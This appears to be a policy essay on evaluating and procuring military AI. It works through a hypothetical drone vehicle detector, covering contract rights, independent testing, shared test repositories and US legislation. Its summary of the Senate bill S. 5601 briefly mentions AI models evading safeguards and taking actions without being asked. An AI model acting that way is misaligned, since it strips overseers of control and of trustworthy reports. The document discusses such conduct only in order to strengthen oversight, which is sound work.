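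The command should also run version 3 of its old detector on every block, because nobody has tuned that version to the suite. In the second purchase, for instance, version 3 might find 78% of vehicles in the screening blocks and 75% in the unused one, which suggests the new pictures are about three points harder. If the finalists drop by nine points on average, the other six points probably come from tuning and from luck in the screening. With a gap that large, the command should replace both screening blocks, instead of one, before the third purchase.

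## Who should hold the evidence, and who should check it?

After three yearly purchases, the second command has 5,000 labelled pictures, scores for up to 60 entries and the results of several surprise checks. The third command, which flies over desert, would save weeks of work by using them, but it may never learn they exist. Evidence can be just as hard to find inside one organisation. For example, operators at the Nimrod aircraft's own base had difficulty finding its safety case.

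Suppose eight commands each test the same detector on 100 vehicles under nets, and its true find rate is 70%. Each command's result has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, but pooling all eight reduces it to about 3.2 points. The results can also be compared. By chance alone, the highest and lowest would typically be about 13 points apart. A gap of 35 points would suggest that nets, weather or cameras affect the detector in ways worth investigating, and no command could see this from its own result.

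### Why evidence does not accumulate

Secrecy is the hardest obstacle to remove because there is often a good reason for it. If an enemy learns that a system often misses targets under camouflage nets, for example, it can buy more nets. But if the command classifies the whole test file, engineers without security clearance can't correct the fault, and outside testers can't check the method. The contract can require an open report with the software version, settings, method and number of cases, and a classified report with the results and weaknesses. It can also require the tests to run on government computers, so that the government has the raw results from the start.

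The supplier may also own what the next buyer needs. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) points out that Britain's standard defence contract conditions cover patents, designs and technical documents but were not written for training data, evaluation data or model weights (the numerical settings a model learns in training). JSP 936 tells projects to consider access to data, algorithms and models, but a supplier can ignore that policy unless its contract includes it.

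CSIS proposes separate rights for each kind of material, and escrow, in which a neutral third party keeps copies in case the supplier fails or refuses access. Suppliers would also have to disclose which outside models and components they use and which countries the computing takes place in. These rights cost money, and a small company may depend on keeping its model to itself. The second command could therefore settle for the right to keep and test version 3, without the right to copy its design or give it to a competitor.

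Many contracts may lack such terms because nobody told the buyer to ask for them. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced two hypothetical projects, one for AI and one for ordinary software, through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main process for buying software. They found weak or missing instructions on managing training data, tracing models, deciding when to retrain and dealing with declining performance. Supplementary guidance fills some of these gaps, but buyers may need to consult 20 documents that the study lists. Lugo and Davis studied documents rather than real purchases, so an experienced project office may already do more than the instructions require.

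The Pentagon can issue standard contract language. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), a memo of 20 October supplied templates that require sellers of language models to document their compliance with the Trump administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The Pentagon could use a similar template to ask sellers for failed tests, though Harper mentions no such template.

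| Contract term | What the supplier would have to accept | Use to the second command |
|---|---|---|
| Access to versions | The buyer keeps a working copy of each delivered version, with its settings | It can run version 3 on new pictures for comparison |
| Access to logs | The buyer owns the raw logs and footage, including flights on which the detector drew no boxes | It can look for missed vehicles |
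| Failed tests | The supplier lists every test of the version on offer, with the date of each test plan | It can see whether 93% was the best of ten results |
| Notice of changes | The supplier gives 30 days' notice of a change to the model, settings or hosting, except in an emergency | It can retest before the change reaches the drone |
| Right to retest | The buyer, or a tester it chooses, may test at any time | It can make surprise checks |
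| Right to share | Results may go to other government buyers and named allies without further permission | It can send them to the third command |

The last two terms need precise wording, because a supplier that must approve each test or report can delay bad news without hiding it. Some commercial software licences forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the seller's consent.

These terms help only if the buyer's staff can interpret what they receive. According to CSIS, a British parliamentary inquiry in 2025 found that AI expertise had limited influence on purchasing decisions. CSIS recommends basic training for all procurement officers and specialist training for those who manage riskier AI projects. Until that training takes effect, the buyer can hire an independent assessor under a separate contract. The assessor's fee should not depend on whether the purchase goes ahead.

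### SIPRI's case for independent testing

Goussac and Boulanin studied how Ukraine, the United States and Britain are speeding up military AI purchases. They found that all three countries are working more closely with suppliers, receiving products in stages, and experimenting with new ways to check safety and lawfulness. They found it harder to establish how the countries apply their published principles on responsible AI in these faster purchases.

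The paper derives three duties for buyers from existing law and policy. A buyer should ask whether it needs AI for the task at all, stay able to test suppliers' claims independently, and make clear who is responsible for each decision. Independent testing matters most for reused evidence. A contract can require a supplier to promise that its system will find 90% of hidden trucks, but someone still has to check this by hiding trucks and counting how many the system finds.

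A government team or trusted outside evaluators can check the evidence, but they have to be in place before the bids arrive. Britain's new fast-track process for buying software and AI is meant to take three months, whereas contracts above £20 million previously took 6.5 years on average to award. A command that starts looking for testers after receiving bids could spend most of those three months finding them.

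Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states write their commitments on responsible AI into their purchasing procedures, publish what they expect of suppliers, and discuss procurement in international talks on military AI. The published expectations should include acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, required documents and test procedures. Suppliers could then design for these requirements from the start, and a losing bidder could see which standard it had missed.

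They don't discuss the risk that an enemy can read the published document too. The second command could publish the rules and the pass mark but keep the pictures and results secret, as with its test suite.

The case for independent testing is strong, but a ministry can't use SIPRI's study to decide how large its test team should be. The study relies on public documents, interviews and a closed workshop, and it doesn't compare purchases made with and without independent tests. Its researchers also acknowledge that the three countries they studied don't represent the rest of the world.

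### A central repository or a market of testers

The Federation of American Scientists thinks suppliers have led testing for too long and wants the Pentagon to take the lead. Its memo proposes a central repository run by the department's Chief Digital and AI Office, with help from the Defense Innovation Unit and a council of AI officials from across the government. The repository would hold benchmarks, results and lessons from earlier projects, so a buyer could follow a model through successive versions. Suppliers would have to take part in benchmarking before the Pentagon awarded a contract.

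CSIS also recommends permanent government test facilities, built around Britain's AI Model Arena, but it trusts private testers more. It proposes that qualified companies sell testing and monitoring directly to the ministry, separately from the AI products they assess. A civilian certificate could be an entry requirement, with additional checks for defence work. The civilian scheme is still developing, so the ministry can't yet rely on a supply of qualified companies.

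The proposals differ most on who should red-team the system. The Federation of American Scientists would give the job to a Pentagon unit because outsiders are unlikely to know enough about classified threats. Goussac and Boulanin accept either internal or outside testers. Congressman Josh Gottheimer made a related argument about powerful general models in November, saying that outside organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

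The sources also differ on how close suppliers and buyers should be. CSIS suggests bringing industry specialists into the ministry for fixed terms while they keep their industry ties. Goussac and Boulanin warn that close collaboration can let industry shape military requirements. Both have a point, since a ministry without specialists also has to rely on the supplier's claims. The ministry could let visiting specialists train staff and design general tests, but exclude them from any decision that affects a former or likely future employer.

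A mixture of these proposals seems best for the second command. Private testers can check ordinary performance and the supplier's statistics, and a government team can test the system against methods the enemy is known to use. The records belong in a central repository, but the hidden pictures should be kept in separate stores so that one leak doesn't spoil them all. Each record should include the version, the settings and the results for each condition, so that the third command can work out what the results mean for desert and towns.

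### The state of independent testing in the United States

The Pentagon's operational test office is the strongest existing example of an independent military tester. The armed services run most trials themselves, but the office examines their plans and reports its own conclusions to Congress. Its reports on the P-8A and the Sergeant York showed why independent reporting matters.

The 2025 cuts reported by War on the Rocks left the office with about half its former staff and nearly 100 fewer programmes to oversee. The remaining programmes get more attention on average only if the office originally oversaw fewer than about 200. The services can still test the dropped programmes well, but Congress loses a second opinion from people outside the service that wants the product.

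Contractors fill part of the gap in AI testing. In February 2024, Scale AI began a pilot with the Pentagon to develop ways of evaluating models for defence. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it is also working with Anduril, Microsoft and the Pentagon on AI for US military commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The company could therefore help to design tests for a market in which it also sells. This overlap doesn't show that it has favoured its own products, but a buyer should bar any company that builds a test from bidding to supply products evaluated with that test.

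Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro has faults, so a second team should also check the builder's work. If 2% of the tasks in a 1,000-task suite are faulty, a random sample of 100 has an 88% chance of including at least one faulty task.

The government is meanwhile expanding its testing of the most advanced general models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a June executive order that directed agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process and asked companies to submit models voluntarily before release. These tests look for dangerous capabilities, particularly in cyberattacks, so a model could pass them and still be a poor planning assistant.

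### Two bills in Congress

A bipartisan Senate bill, S. 5601, would make the largest AI suppliers report security problems to the Pentagon. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on 29 September 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). It covers companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, or bids for that amount, if they have also spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years or use a model from a company that has.

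These companies would have to say who can access their model weights, and report thefts, sabotage and other serious security incidents. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, adds that they would also report past evasions of safeguards and actions that a model took without being asked. At least every 90 days, they would certify that their information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report an acute national security risk, and seven days to report a weakness or worrying behaviour after establishing that it is serious.

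Under the bill, the Pentagon would learn of some failures that suppliers might otherwise keep to themselves. But the accounts of the bill don't mention any right for the Pentagon to retest a model or share the results with another buyer. The detector's supplier would probably fall below the $100 million threshold. Because the bill is mainly about security, even a much larger supplier might not have to report that its detector had started to miss more vehicles under nets.

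S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and it appears to have had no vote by early December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The annual defence authorisation act could change more contracts. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that both chambers' versions would make "government purpose rights" the default. Under existing procurement rules, these rights let the government use and share technical data for its own purposes, including competitive purchases and cooperation with allies, but not for commercial sale. Field notes that the Senate's version is narrower and doesn't specify how the rights would reach commercial suppliers or subcontractors. That omission matters for AI because a company that sells a drone may have licensed the model from another company.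 The rights are also of little use unless the contract requires the supplier to hand over the data.

The House version would also create a programme to identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development to operation. The programme could produce a central record of failures, although it wouldn't necessarily include the successful tests needed to calculate a failure rate. The same bill contains a framework for deploying AI models quickly, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

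At last report, Congress had not finished the act. The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version eight days earlier. In mid-November, Senator Tim Kaine expected the act and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December, and the provisions could still change or be dropped in the final negotiations.

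### What an ally's test can replace

Suppose an ally has tested version 4 on 400 vehicles under nets in its own mountains, and the detector found 80% of them. The second command has the same version, settings and camera. It can probably accept the ally's measurements of battery life in the cold and the detector's power use without repeating them. The find rate depends more on local nets and vehicles, so the command needs a small trial of its own to check whether it can rely on the ally's figure. Drug regulators use similar trials, called bridging studies, to decide whether foreign trial results apply to their own populations.

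The command could hide 50 vehicles and repeat the full trial if the detector found 34 or fewer. If the detector's true local find rate were also 80%, the command would repeat the full trial only about 3% of the time. At 60%, it would do so about 90% of the time, but at 70%, only 43% of the time. A small trial can therefore save the command from repeating most of the ally's work if it would tolerate a 70% find rate. Otherwise, it needs to test with more vehicles.

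The two forces also have to count finds in the same way. An ally that counts any box touching a vehicle will report a higher find rate than a command that requires the location to within 20 metres. Goussac and Boulanin say states are changing their procurement without learning from each other or sharing a common vocabulary. They suggest using existing international meetings on military AI to compare practices. An agreed test report would be a useful start, and it wouldn't require any state to reveal its pictures.

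Where an ally can't release its data, another state can send software to be tested where the data is held, as in Denmark's arrangement with Ukraine's Avengers Labs. The sending state has to trust the host's labels, so it should bring some of its own pictures to test the process. It also needs permission from the supplier and from any country whose export controls apply. The United States has treaties with Australia and Britain that ease export licensing for some defence goods, but a licence to send software abroad doesn't oblige the recipient to accept the sender's test results.

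Each state must still make its own legal judgement, because allies have accepted different rules of international law. Britain, for example, has joined the treaty banning cluster munitions, while the United States has not. Both could accept the same measurements of how a cluster weapon scatters its bomblets and still reach opposite conclusions about whether they may use it.

A state also has to decide how much risk to accept and whether its own people can keep the risk within that limit. If the ally's analysts check half as many boxes an hour as the second command's analysts, their success in catching wrong labels is weak evidence that the second command's analysts will catch them too. The senior officer who has to vouch for foreign AI in British service can use the ally's test report, but should ask for a timed trial with British analysts before signing.
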